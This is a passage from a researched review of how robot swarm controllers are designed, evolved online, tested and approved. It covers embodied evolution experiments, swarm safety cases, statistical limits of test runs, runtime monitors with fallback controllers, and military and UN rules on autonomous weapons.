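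People have also won such comparisons. Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2021) gave human designers the same constraints as Cedrata, an AutoMoDe method that builds behaviour trees for robots that can send signals. The designers reliably found good trees, but Cedrata and two variants with different search algorithms did not find the same communication strategies. As with Vanilla in 2015, good controllers were available but the algorithms did not find them.

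One possible reason is that a signal is useless until some robots send it and others respond to it. A person can plan both halves together, but an algorithm that adds one half at a time gets no improvement in the score from the first. The sheep already responded to colour, so a shepherd could have an immediate effect by switching on the right light. However, Habanero did find both halves of its pheromone strategies, so an automatic method can overcome this obstacle.

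### People working with language models

A designer today could also write the controller with help from a language model. Searches in October 2026 found no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compared an automatic method with human swarm designers, whether or not they used a language model. Researchers have mostly measured other things. For example, Majeed and Majid compared language models with one another, and *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) reports an 85% success rate for code that a language model wrote during a mission.

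*Auto-HSI* (2026) compares state machines written by a language model with 15 that people had designed. The two were similar in about 91% of 270 trials, so the model can often reproduce a human design. The comparison can't show that the model's design is better, because it uses the human version as the correct answer.

A direct experiment would need five groups: people writing controllers freely, people writing freely with a language model, people restricted to modules, a language model alone, and Chocolate. In at least part of the experiment, the free designers should be able to test on robots, to show how much that helps. In their 2016 review, *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, Francesca and Birattari suggest generating tasks at random and using separate sets for design and testing, so that nobody can choose tasks that suit a favourite method. They also call for independent evaluations,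 and then knew of no automatic design method that an outside group had included in its own study. The comparisons with human designers described here also all come from IRIDIA.

With ten controllers per group for each of five tasks, the final tests would take 250 runs, or a little over eight hours of robot time at two minutes per run. At four hours per controller, the three groups of people would need 600 hours to design their controllers, which may be why the existing studies have so few designers.

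## Letting robots change their controllers during the mission

The people and algorithms in these comparisons all finished their controllers before the robots started work. In online design, the robots keep changing their controllers during the mission. For swarms, this usually means embodied evolution, in which the robots run the evolutionary algorithm themselves, without a central computer to compare the candidates.

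### How embodied evolution works

Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, describe a loop that every robot repeats:

1. The robot runs its current controller and, in most versions, keeps a score of how well it is doing.
2. When it comes within range of another robot, it sends its controller's parameters, often with the score, and stores what it receives.
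3. After a fixed time, or when a store of virtual energy runs out, it selects from the stored parameters, usually preferring those with high scores.
4. It combines or mutates the selected parameters, and the result takes over the robot.

Each new controller starts wherever the previous one left the robot, so comparisons between controllers are unfair. A good controller that takes over in a corner can score worse than a poor one that takes over next to the target. Some algorithms therefore test promising controllers again before relying on their scores.

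The robots also have to score themselves from what they can sense, such as collisions or collected items. In all the studies Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto reviewed that gave the robots a task, each robot scored only its own performance. This can make the group perform worse. For example, if every robot heads for the largest patch of food, the swarm may bring back less than if the robots spread out.

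### Eight robots and a lamp

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (*Embodied Evolution*, 2002) built the first working system, with eight robots 12 cm across. The robots had to reach a lamp in the middle of a 130 by 200 cm pen, and an electrified floor powered them. When a robot reached the lamp, a fixed program drove it to a random place at the edge so that it could start again. Another fixed program turned robots that seemed to be stuck.

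Each robot's neural network had only four weights, all whole numbers from −8 to 7. Its one sensor input indicated which of two light sensors was brighter. The robot also kept an "energy" value between 10 and 255, which had nothing to do with its battery. In simplified form, every robot ran this program:

```
set all four weights to 0
repeat:
    drive according to the current weights
    if at the lamp:
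        energy = min(energy + 127, 255)
    with probability energy / 255:
        choose one weight at random
        broadcast that weight plus -1, 0 or +1
        energy = max(energy - 1, 10)
    if a weight arrives from another robot:
        with probability 1 - energy / 255:
            replace own weight with the one received
```

Suppose robot A has an energy of 200 and robot B has 50, and they are close enough to communicate, which means less than about 4 cm apart. A broadcasts in 78% of steps and B accepts 80% of what it receives, so A replaces one of B's weights in about 63% of steps. B replaces one of A's weights in only about 4% of steps. Weights from robots that often reach the lamp therefore spread, although no robot receives another's score.

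The evolved robots reached the lamp about as often as robots with hand-tuned weights. Watson and colleagues claim that evolution did better, but their statistical test gives this a probability of 0.935, just short of the usual threshold of 0.95. The evolved robots also used different strategies. Some looped towards the lamp, always turning the same way, while others reversed along a small arc to correct their heading.

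A robot keeps its energy when it accepts a new weight, so it may spread that weight because of energy it gained by visiting the lamp with earlier weights. Watson and colleagues allow this because the new controller usually resembles the old one, and because it saves the time needed to score each controller from zero.

### Evolution without a score

An algorithm called mEDEA has no score at all. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, designed it for robots that have to survive in an unknown environment. In their simulations, each robot ran this program:

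```
start with random weights
repeat:
    for 400 steps:
        if the robot has weights and energy:
            drive according to the weights
            broadcast all the weights to robots in range
        store any weights received
    delete own weights
    if the store is not empty:
        choose one stored set at random
        alter it slightly and adopt it
    empty the store
```

Selection takes place across the swarm even though each robot chooses at random, because a controller that reaches more robots has more chances to be chosen. If every robot stores five sets of weights, one from each robot it met, a controller that reached 12 robots will have an average of 12/5 = 2.4 copies in the next generation, and one that reached three will have 0.6. If every robot met every other, all the controllers would have the same chance and selection would stop.

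Selection in mEDEA therefore favours controllers that keep a robot running and bring it close to others. This helps if the mission is to gather. If the robots have to spread out and monitor a field, a robot whose controller does this well meets few others and passes on few copies of it, while a controller that steers its robot towards others spreads through the swarm. The swarm could become steadily worse at its mission even though the algorithm was working as designed.

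Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues tested mEDEA with 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations, the robots only had to meet. For the next 75, each robot also used one unit of energy per step and had to find four food items per generation, worth 100 units each, to replace it. The robots received no signal that conditions had changed. The researchers report that the algorithm coped with the change, but the simulation automatically refilled robots that had run out of energy, whereas someone would have to fetch a real robot stranded in a field.

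Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues also ran mEDEA on 20 real e-pucks and report that it performed "remarkably well" despite technical problems. Since mEDEA does not score controllers on a mission, this is evidence that they can survive and spread on real robots, but not that they would do useful work.

One remedy is to bring back a score, as *Improving survivability in environment-driven distributed evolutionary algorithms through explicit relative fitness* does by adding to mEDEA a measure of how well a robot is doing relative to those around it. The aim is to keep a large swarm running with enough spare energy for tasks a user might set later. The algorithm used by Watson's team ties the spread of controllers directly to the task, because a robot that never reaches the lamp soon broadcasts in only about 4% of steps.

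### Robots that simulate their own swarm

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues moved the simulator onto the robots. They used nine Xpucks, which are e-pucks with an added computer powerful enough to run hundreds of simulations at once. In a 2 m by 1.5 m arena, the swarm had to push a blue frisbee in one direction. The score was the frisbee's speed in that direction, divided by the robots' top speed of 13 cm/s.

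Each robot maintained 256 behaviour trees and scored each one in a one-minute simulation of the whole swarm. It kept the best 64 unchanged and replaced some of the others with new, combined or mutated trees. After each generation, which took 12 seconds on average, it broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with good ones from other robots. Every two minutes, the robot loaded its current best tree as its controller. In a 16-minute run, each robot used seven trees in succession.

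The table shows the real scores, averaged over all 20 runs and for the first run alone.

| Set of trees | Average of 20 runs | First run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.003 | −0.113 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.061 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 0.033 | −0.081 |
| 7 | 0.085 | 0.174 |

The swarm improved on average, and in 11 of the 20 runs the last set of trees scored above 0.1. In four runs, however, the last set moved the frisbee the wrong way overall. Test results can also become outdated quickly. In the first run, an approver who tested the third set would have seen a fairly good swarm, but by the sixth set the swarm was pushing the frisbee backwards.

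The simulated score at the end of the runs averaged 0.21, compared with 0.085 on the real robots. Jones and colleagues compared the two scores for each run, found a significant difference in only two of the 20 runs, and attributed the other differences to sampling error. But scores from single two-minute tests vary so much that they can easily hide a real drop. Over all 20 runs, the loss of about 60% is far too large to be chance, so evolving on the robots did not remove the reality gap.

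Part of the gap may come from differences between the robots' controllers. Kuckling warns that a robot's simulation can overestimate cooperation if the other robots run different controllers. In the run that did best in simulation, seven of the nine robots ended up with the same tree, and the other two shared a different one.

People could read the trees once they had been simplified. The dominant tree in that run had 134 nodes, which software reduced to nine without changing its behaviour. The researchers could then see that a robot circles anticlockwise until it sees blue, turns towards it and pushes. Simulations showed that one robot often pushes the frisbee in a circle, while two together can keep it moving in the right direction. After the experiment, the team used this finding to rewrite the tree by hand, which improved its overall performance by about 10%. During a run, however, new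 trees replaced old ones every two minutes without anyone reading them.

### Other tests and social learning

Kuckling found only a few studies of embodied evolution in swarms. One used eight real e-pucks for a cleaning task. Another developed odNEAT, a version of NEAT that runs on the robots, and tested it with five simulated e-pucks on gathering, driving towards light and moving together.

Researchers increasingly call such methods social learning, because the robots learn from one another while they work. One study in Kuckling's overview used 25 to 200 kilobots, which are very small and simple robots, in simulation and in reality. Human designers fixed the form of the controller, a probabilistic rule for gathering, and the robots tuned its parameters using a model of how languages evolve. This limits unexpected behaviour much more than evolving a whole controller does.

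According to Díez and Aznar, Hiraga (2026) developed a method in which robots use local interactions to change both the weights and the structure of their neural networks. Díez and Aznar chose a fixed network structure for their own robots because searching over structures takes much more computing.

### What the swarm gains

Supporters of embodied evolution argue that it avoids the reality gap because the controllers keep developing after deployment. This is true of the robots built by Watson's team, which gained energy only by reaching a real lamp, but much less true of the Xpucks, which learned from a simulator that the researchers had fitted to that arena beforehand. If an Xpuck's wheel had worn out, the robot would still have simulated nine healthy robots. O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield had tried evolving the simulator along with the controller in 2014, but according to Jones and colleagues,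 each robot simulated only itself.

Using many robots also makes real-world trials more practical. Watson and colleagues discuss an example from two critics of evolutionary robotics, in which testing 100 generations on a single robot would take about five years. With 100 robots working in parallel, the same tests would take about 18 days, and each robot would spend less time running bad controllers.

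The main potential benefit of changing controllers during the mission is that robots could adapt to damage and to conditions that nobody simulated, but there is little evidence of this in real swarms. The Xpuck runs kept the same arena, robots and task throughout. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto cite a simulation study in which a population responded appropriately when food grew back at a different rate, but they say that researchers had not studied such changes enough and that the tasks solved by then were simple.

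### What becomes harder to predict

An approver can test the same fixed controller that will be deployed. With embodied evolution, the test covers only the starting controllers and the procedure for changing them. Running the test again doesn't solve this, because different chance meetings between robots can lead the swarm to different controllers.

The robots also stop being identical. A robot in the lamp experiment has 16⁴ = 65,536 possible sets of weights, few enough to simulate them all. But eight robots, each with its own set, have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. Testing every controller alone, or in a swarm of identical robots, would give little information about most of these mixed swarms.

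Exchanging one weight at a time may also produce a controller that no robot has run before. For example, a robot that loops towards the lamp may receive a weight from one that reverses to correct its heading, and the resulting controller may follow neither strategy. Approving each weight separately would therefore not be enough to approve the controller.

Finally, robots that evolve their controllers during a mission test bad ones in the real world. Kuckling warns that these robots can damage themselves or their surroundings, especially early on, and that the long running times strain batteries and make sensor and motor failures more likely. Simulating candidate controllers first, as the Xpucks did, filters out some of the worst ones, but only if the simulator reproduces the danger.

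### Ways to limit the change

The simplest limit is a fixed range for each parameter, as in the lamp experiment. This can guarantee something about a single robot, such as its top speed, but it still allows a huge number of swarms whose robots run different controllers. A narrow range around a tested controller would be safer, but the swarm could then adapt only to small changes.

A second limit is to keep safety rules outside the part that evolves. Every Xpuck ran a fixed program that turned it away from any obstacle its proximity sensors detected, and the evolved tree acted only when the way was clear. Evolution could not remove this rule, but the rule covered only objects the robot could sense. The frisbee was too low for the sensors to detect, which let the robots push it as the task required, but the rule would also have failed to protect any other object that low.

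Logging has also worked on real robots. Jones and colleagues recorded the robots' positions, the ancestry and simulated score of every tree, and the full text of each robot's best tree in every generation. An investigator could therefore tell which tree a robot was running when something went wrong and trace that tree's ancestry. Their log depended on a tracking system and a central computer connected by Wi-Fi, which a swarm in the field may not have. A log also can only help after something has gone wrong.

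Map-based adaptation is stricter because the robots may switch only to controllers that people made and tested beforehand. When the score drops, the swarm tries another stored controller and uses the result to update the predicted scores of similar ones. For example, if worn wheels make a fast controller perform badly, the swarm lowers its predictions for other fast controllers and tries a slow one next. It may therefore need only a few trials to find a controller that works.

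An approver could test every controller in the repertoire, and the switches between them, before deployment. The swarm would still need a way to measure its own performance and agree on when to switch, or its robots would again run different controllers. It also could not recover from damage that made every stored controller fail. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto cite work by Cully, Clune and Mouret (2014) on how single robots can recover quickly from damage. The swarm experiments with the lamp, mEDEA and the Xpucks did not restrict robots to a tested repertoire.

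Those experiments also did not require approval before an update spread. Designers could add this step by letting one robot try a new controller away from people while the others keep the old one, and releasing it to the swarm only after someone has checked the log. This would slow adaptation considerably. Nine Xpucks load up to 63 trees in 16 minutes, and a person reading one tree per minute would need over an hour to get through 63. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto also argue that users cannot be expected to supervise learning closely, and that such supervision may be impossible in the missions where adaptation is most useful.

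Software could do part of the checking. An Xpuck simulates 256 one-minute trials in about 12 seconds, the computing time of one generation, so it could test a tree from 256 starting positions before loading it. It could reject any tree that brought two robots too close together or took one into a forbidden area. Some tests should include robots running other trees, because the new tree will have to work alongside them. The check would still miss any danger that the simulator doesn't model.

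## Deciding whether a controller is predictable enough to use

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from logs, simulations and robot tests is enough to justify using a controller. Engineers in safety-critical industries often organise this decision around an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that links the two. For example, they might claim that no robot will enter the forbidden zone in a warehouse, and cite ten laboratory runs in which no robot did so. In the argument, they would have to explain why those runs justify confidence about the warehouse. Writing the argument down helps an approver find the weakest point, which is often an untested assumption.

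### AERoS, a process for swarms

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *AERoS* how to build a safety case for a robot swarm. They point out that existing robot standards cover the safety of individual robots but not hazards that arise when robots interact. Their example is a public cloakroom where robots collect, store and return jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 people.

The process has six stages, adapted from guidance on machine learning:

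1. **Scope.** The team describes the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as robots blocking a critical path. It then sets safety requirements for the swarm as a whole.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into measurable limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case.
3. **Data.** The team decides what information each robot may use, where to test the swarm and what to measure.
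4. **Design.** A person or an algorithm produces the controller, and the team records the reasons for its choices.
5. **Verification.** The team checks the controller against each limit, using formal analysis, simulation or physical tests.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the controller, lists the differences it expects between tests and reality, and tests again in realistic scenarios with an emergency stop for the whole swarm.

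At each stage, the team also completes a standard diagram that connects claims to evidence. The six completed arguments make up the safety case. If a problem appears, the team can return to an earlier stage.

The example requirements for the cloakroom are concrete:

- The swarm has fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s in a day without faults.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary after ten seconds.
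- Robots travel at less than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a visitor.
- High-speed collisions increase by less than 0.1% when communication fails completely in 10% of the swarm.

No team could check the last requirement on real robots. If the swarm has fewer than one high-speed collision a day, an increase of 0.1% would be less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. Another requirement, fewer than two such collisions in a day with faults, is far easier to test.

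For the limit on stationary robots, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using a probabilistic state machine to calculate how long robots stay in each state. This is easy for the two-state gathering controller. A robot on the black disc leaves "stop" with a probability of 0.25 at every step, and there are 100 steps in ten seconds, so the probability that a stop lasts longer than ten seconds is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. The calculation doesn't cover a robot that is trying to move but is stuck behind others. Only simulations and physical tests can show how often that happens.

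Formal analysis of the whole swarm is much harder. *Towards applied swarm robotics* explains that early methods suffered from state explosion, in which the number of situations to check grows too fast. Twenty robots with four states each have about 1.1 trillion combinations of states, even without counting their positions. A model that only counts how many robots are in each state has 1,771 combinations. But it doesn't record the robots' positions, so it can't support a claim about a forbidden zone unless "in the zone" is one of its states.

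AERoS is still more of a plan than a proven method. A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory, a much smaller setting than an event with 10,000 visitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues did not give a complete worked example or cover robots that learn, leaving both for future work. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and concentrates on verification. It criticises earlier formal models for not using data from actual simulations. Without such data, a proof about the model may not hold for the actual swarm.

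### One claim for three controllers

The gathering arena has a white disc 60 cm across. Suppose that a circle 40 cm across in the middle of the disc is forbidden. The remaining white border, 10 cm wide, serves as a warning strip. Without it, a robot would detect the forbidden circle only after entering it.

The claim is that when 20 robots start outside the white disc, none of them enters the forbidden zone during a 120-second run. It depends on three supporting claims:

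- Every robot detects the border.
- The controller then keeps the robot out of the zone, whatever else it senses.
- Other robots don't push it in.

The design method matters most for the second claim. In a hand-written program, the author can give top priority to a rule that makes the robot turn on the spot if any ground sensor detects white, and keep turning until none does. A reviewer can confirm that no other line overrides this rule. At 0.16 m/s, the sensors travel at most 1.6 cm over the border before the rule takes effect, which leaves 8.4 cm to spare.

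A Chocolate controller can react to the border through its white-floor condition. None of its behaviours turns a robot away from a colour, so its safest option is to switch to "stop" and stay there. The robot then stays out of the zone but no longer contributes to the mission. An approver has to check that every moving state has a white-floor transition to "stop", that no competing condition can be met on white floor, and that no transition leads out of "stop" there.

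If the controller passes these checks, the approver can calculate the risk. Suppose the white-floor condition has a probability of 0.9. A robot that crosses the border head-on at full speed moves 1.6 cm per step and needs one more step to stop after the condition comes true. It has at least five chances to stop in time, and the probability that it misses all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If each of the 20 robots reaches the border once, a robot will enter the zone in at most about one run in 5,000. If the condition's probability were 0.5, a robot could enter the zone in up to 47% of runs.

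The search is unlikely to produce such transitions, because the gathering score does not depend on the white disc. The user would have to either include the zone in the score and check the result, or add the transitions by hand.

An approver can use an EvoStick network's weights to check whether the robot could drive forwards on white floor. A wheel turns forwards only if its weighted sum is above zero. For each wheel, the approver sets the ground readings to white, gives every other input the value that raises the sum most, and calculates the sum. If both sums are zero or less, the robot can't drive forwards on white. The example network fails this test, because it drives forwards at about 11 cm/s on white floor when a lamp is ahead to its right. Software can calculate similar bounds for networks with hidden layers, but as networks grow, the bounds tend to become too loose to be useful or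 take too long to compute.

| Evidence | Hand-written rule | Chocolate state machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to white for every set of readings | Code review or proof | Transitions and their probabilities | Calculated bounds for small networks, otherwise mostly samples |
| Reason for the response | The author can explain it | The modules have a stated purpose, but their combination may not | Usually none |
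| Reliability of the ground sensors | Physical tests | Physical tests | Physical tests |
| Effect of pushing and crowding | Simulation and physical tests | Simulation and physical tests | Simulation and physical tests |

The last two rows are the same for all three controllers. A proof about the hand-written rule doesn't predict what the swarm will do if the sensors can't distinguish dirty white paint from grey floor, or if five robots push a sixth across the border. As with AutoMoDe's modules, the swarm can fail even when each part is correct. A readable controller strengthens one part of the case, so the approver can spend more of the test time on the others.

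### What a run without failures shows

Tests can also support the whole claim directly. If every run has the same probability p of a failure and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. A swarm that fails in one run out of four would pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time.

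| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Robot time at two minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 2 hours |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 100 hours |

A failure rate of 1% per mission may still be too high. Over 100 missions, a swarm with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

The team has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If it plans for 59 and one fails, it can't replace that run with another. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 runs to show a failure rate below 5%. If the team changes the controller after a failure, it has to start the count again.

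The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent samples of the conditions in which the swarm will work. Ten runs from the same starting positions, on the same afternoon and with the same fresh batteries, provide less information than ten varied ones. Twenty robots in one run don't count as 20 tests, because a single traffic jam can affect them all. A million simulated runs without a failure put a very low upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but the rate with real robots may be much higher.

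An adversary breaks the assumption completely, because the adversary chooses the conditions. Suppose one starting arrangement in 1,000 always makes the swarm fail. A test with 299 random arrangements has a 74% chance of missing it. In ordinary use, the swarm would fail about once in 1,000 runs, but an opponent who knew the arrangement could make it fail every time. In the arena, someone could cover the white border with grey tape. An obvious attack on the simple aggregation controller would be to use the back-to-back pairs found by mathematical analysis.

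Random tests therefore provide little evidence about how a swarm will handle deliberate attacks. A team that expects an adversary also needs people to try to defeat the swarm, preferably with full knowledge of the controller. Even if they fail, the team can't calculate the probability that the swarm will withstand a real attack, because a cleverer opponent might succeed.

### US and UK military rules

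The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover a swarm that only searches or surveys.

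Changes made after operational testing require new checks that safety features still work. These checks must identify new operating states and changes in the transitions between states. For a Chocolate controller, a program could list both by comparing the old and new state machines. A retrained neural network may have no explicit states to compare, so the team would have to test it to find changes in its behaviour.

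The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, puts into practice the ethical principles of the ministry's 2022 AI policy. Under these principles, the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems and their outputs. The ministry must also keep reviewing and testing the systems' reliability, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. A new model of robot could count as a new context.

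Both sets of rules may change, so an approver should check which version is in force. Garzón Ramos and Hauert ask whether a swarm in the open should follow fixed control rules or learn and adapt. Both sets already make online learning burdensome, and each change to what an armed swarm has learned could require another round of tests.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible international instrument. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

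The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises the July draft's requirements on predictability. The draft called for tests in realistic and variable environments. It also called for functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, though the word "adequately" does not specify an acceptable failure rate. It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires.

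According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft also called for assurances that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. It required the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and restrictions such as limits on time, area and the number of engagements.

An earlier text in the negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons had asked states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that this language was gone. By July, the draft again required all four qualities.

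On 3 September, the chair softened a related paragraph. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). When he presented the adopted report the following week, he said that the elements require that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A state could apparently meet this requirement with good documentation and tests, without using a readable controller or showing that operators had understood it.

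On 3 September, the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. An earlier version, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), told states not to manufacture or acquire weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

States still disagreed on some points when they joined the consensus. In the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said it understood the rule on mission parameters to still allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, a swarm might be allowed to change how it flies but not what it attacks. Türkiye also said the report should not require states to share source code or training data, which an independent assessor might need.

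The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. For now, an approver can use the elements as a guide to what many governments expect, but they create no new treaty obligation.

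### Performance and assurability

In the e-puck experiments, controllers that were easier to assure did not always perform worse. In the 2021 comparison, Chocolate's controllers were easier to read than the evolved networks and also scored better on real robots.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against the same assumption for machine learning in general in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She says simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the inputs have clear meanings. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in US courts. She also objects to explaining a black box after the fact, because the explanation will sometimes mislead unless it is completely faithful to the model, in which case it could replace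 the model.

Her argument fits the e-puck well because its sensor readings have plain meanings, such as "obstacle on the left". A single camera pixel has no such meaning, and few people could write rules that recognise a crumpled shirt from thousands of pixels. In the EgoSwarm experiment, the large neural network succeeded far more often than hand-written rules. For tasks like these, requiring a fully readable controller could mean using one that rarely works.

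In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London makes a more general case for accepting opaque systems. Doctors have long used drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understood, because trials showed that the drugs worked. London argues that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation. Applying his argument to swarms would mean approving a neural network that passes enough good tests.

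This argument is strongest when there are many tests and they resemble the conditions of use. Large drug trials can involve thousands of patients, whereas researchers often test a swarm controller ten times. A military opponent might also study an armed swarm's test results and choose conditions in which it will fail, a problem that doesn't arise with diseases. Inspecting the swarm's controller can reveal weaknesses that random tests would miss.

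The EgoSwarm result doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares the network with only one set of hand-written rules. Better rules, or modules combined by an algorithm, might have narrowed the gap. Changing the sensor is another option, as the simple laser-sensor rule in the university corridor showed. A team that can afford a better sensor may be able to keep both the performance and a readable rule.

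Engineers want swarms that are flexible but also controllable and predictable, and Vega and Nowzari (2025) describe a tension between these goals in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*. They suggest that a system whose group behaviour follows too obviously from its parts is probably inflexible. If they are right, a swarm that can cope with unfamiliar situations will sometimes surprise the people who approved it.

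They also argue that emergence depends on what the observer knows. This means research can make a controller more predictable without changing it or making the robots perform worse. The proofs about the simple aggregation controller did this by identifying starting positions in which it fails.

Both positions are therefore partly right. For simple robots with meaningful sensor readings, there is little reason to accept an opaque controller. For robots that use cameras and do difficult physical tasks, a neural network may perform so much better that excluding it is unreasonable. But if a controller can't get approval, it is of no use to its owner, however well it performs. *Towards applied swarm robotics* notes that civil drone swarms typically need waivers and exemptions, and that uncertainty about their behaviour is a key reason for regulators' reluctance.

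### Combining networks with simpler parts

A team can put neural networks inside a readable state machine, as Arlequin and Nata do. The approver can then tell when each network will stop controlling the robot, without knowing how the network works, if every state that contains a network switches to a hand-written "stop" state when the floor is white and no other transition competes with that one.

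The structure can limit what a network does without making the network useful. For example, the network might keep driving robots towards the border until half the swarm stands motionless around the zone. The mission would then fail, even though no robot had entered the zone.

A different arrangement leaves the neural controller intact and adds a monitor and a simple fallback controller. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. At every step, it works as follows:

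1. The neural controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the robot.
3. If the fallback could still keep the robot safe from there, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over until the robot is well clear of the danger.

The monitor has to trigger the fallback early enough for the drone to stop before the boundary. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 m to stop. A one-second delay adds another 8 m, and allowing for a 3 m error in its satellite position brings the total to 19 m. If the monitor triggers the fallback only when the drone is 10 m away, the drone can't stop in time, however well the fallback works.

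The approver can then concentrate on the monitor and the fallback, which are much smaller than the network. Both may fail if they use the same faulty sensor as the network, so an independent sensor is worth having. In the arena, grey tape over the border would make the network, the monitor and the fallback all fail together.

A fallback that is safe for one robot may not be safe for a swarm of 20. A robot that stops suddenly can block those behind it, and drones may collide if many of them turn away from a boundary at once. Fixed-wing drones can't stop in the air. The team therefore has to test what happens when one robot, several robots, or the whole swarm switches to the fallback.

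The monitor also changes performance, as the collision protection on the TurtleBots did. If the fallback controls the robots for 30% of a run, the score is a poor measure of the network alone. Training the network with the monitor in place should reduce interventions. It could also make the network dependent on the monitor, so the team should retest before removing or loosening the monitor.

### A choice between two controllers

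Suppose a designer has two controllers for the gathering mission with the forbidden zone: a Chocolate state machine and a neural network with a hidden layer. She tests each in 59 runs on real robots, with these invented results.

| | State machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 10,500 | 12,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Runs below 8,000 points | 3 | 9 |
| Runs with a robot in the zone | 0 | 0 |
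| Response to the white border | Stops with a probability of 0.9 per step | Known only for the readings tested |

If the swarm will perform the mission many times and an occasional bad run or a robot in the zone does little harm, the network is the better choice. Over 100 runs, it should score about 1.2 million points, compared with 1.05 million for the state machine.

The decision changes if every run has to reach 8,000 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the state machine will fall short in about 5% of runs and the network in about 16%. The state machine is the safer choice, but the tests don't prove that it meets a 5% limit. With three low scores in 59 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 13%.

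If the forbidden zone is a hard limit, the test results alone don't show which controller is less likely to violate it. Each had 59 clean runs, so the upper bound on the violation rate is just under 5% for both. But the designer can calculate from the state machine's transitions that a robot should enter the zone in at most about one run in 5,000. To show this by testing alone, she would need about 15,000 clean runs, or 500 hours of robot time.

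Her calculation assumes that the ground sensors work and that no robot gets pushed over the border. She can test both assumptions, for example by dirtying the white paint and starting all 20 robots close to the disc. If robots do get pushed over the border, she has to widen it or reject the controller.

She could also give the network a monitor that turns robots away from white floor, and test the combination in another 59 runs. If the combination's mean score dropped to 11,000 and its spread stayed the same, she should still choose the state machine, because an extra 500 points wouldn't make up for so many poor runs. If it averaged 15,000 and almost never scored below 8,000, she should prefer the network, as long as the monitor also passed the tests with dirty paint and crowded robots. If an opponent could bring grey tape to the arena, she shouldn't approve either controller until the robots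 have another way to detect the zone.
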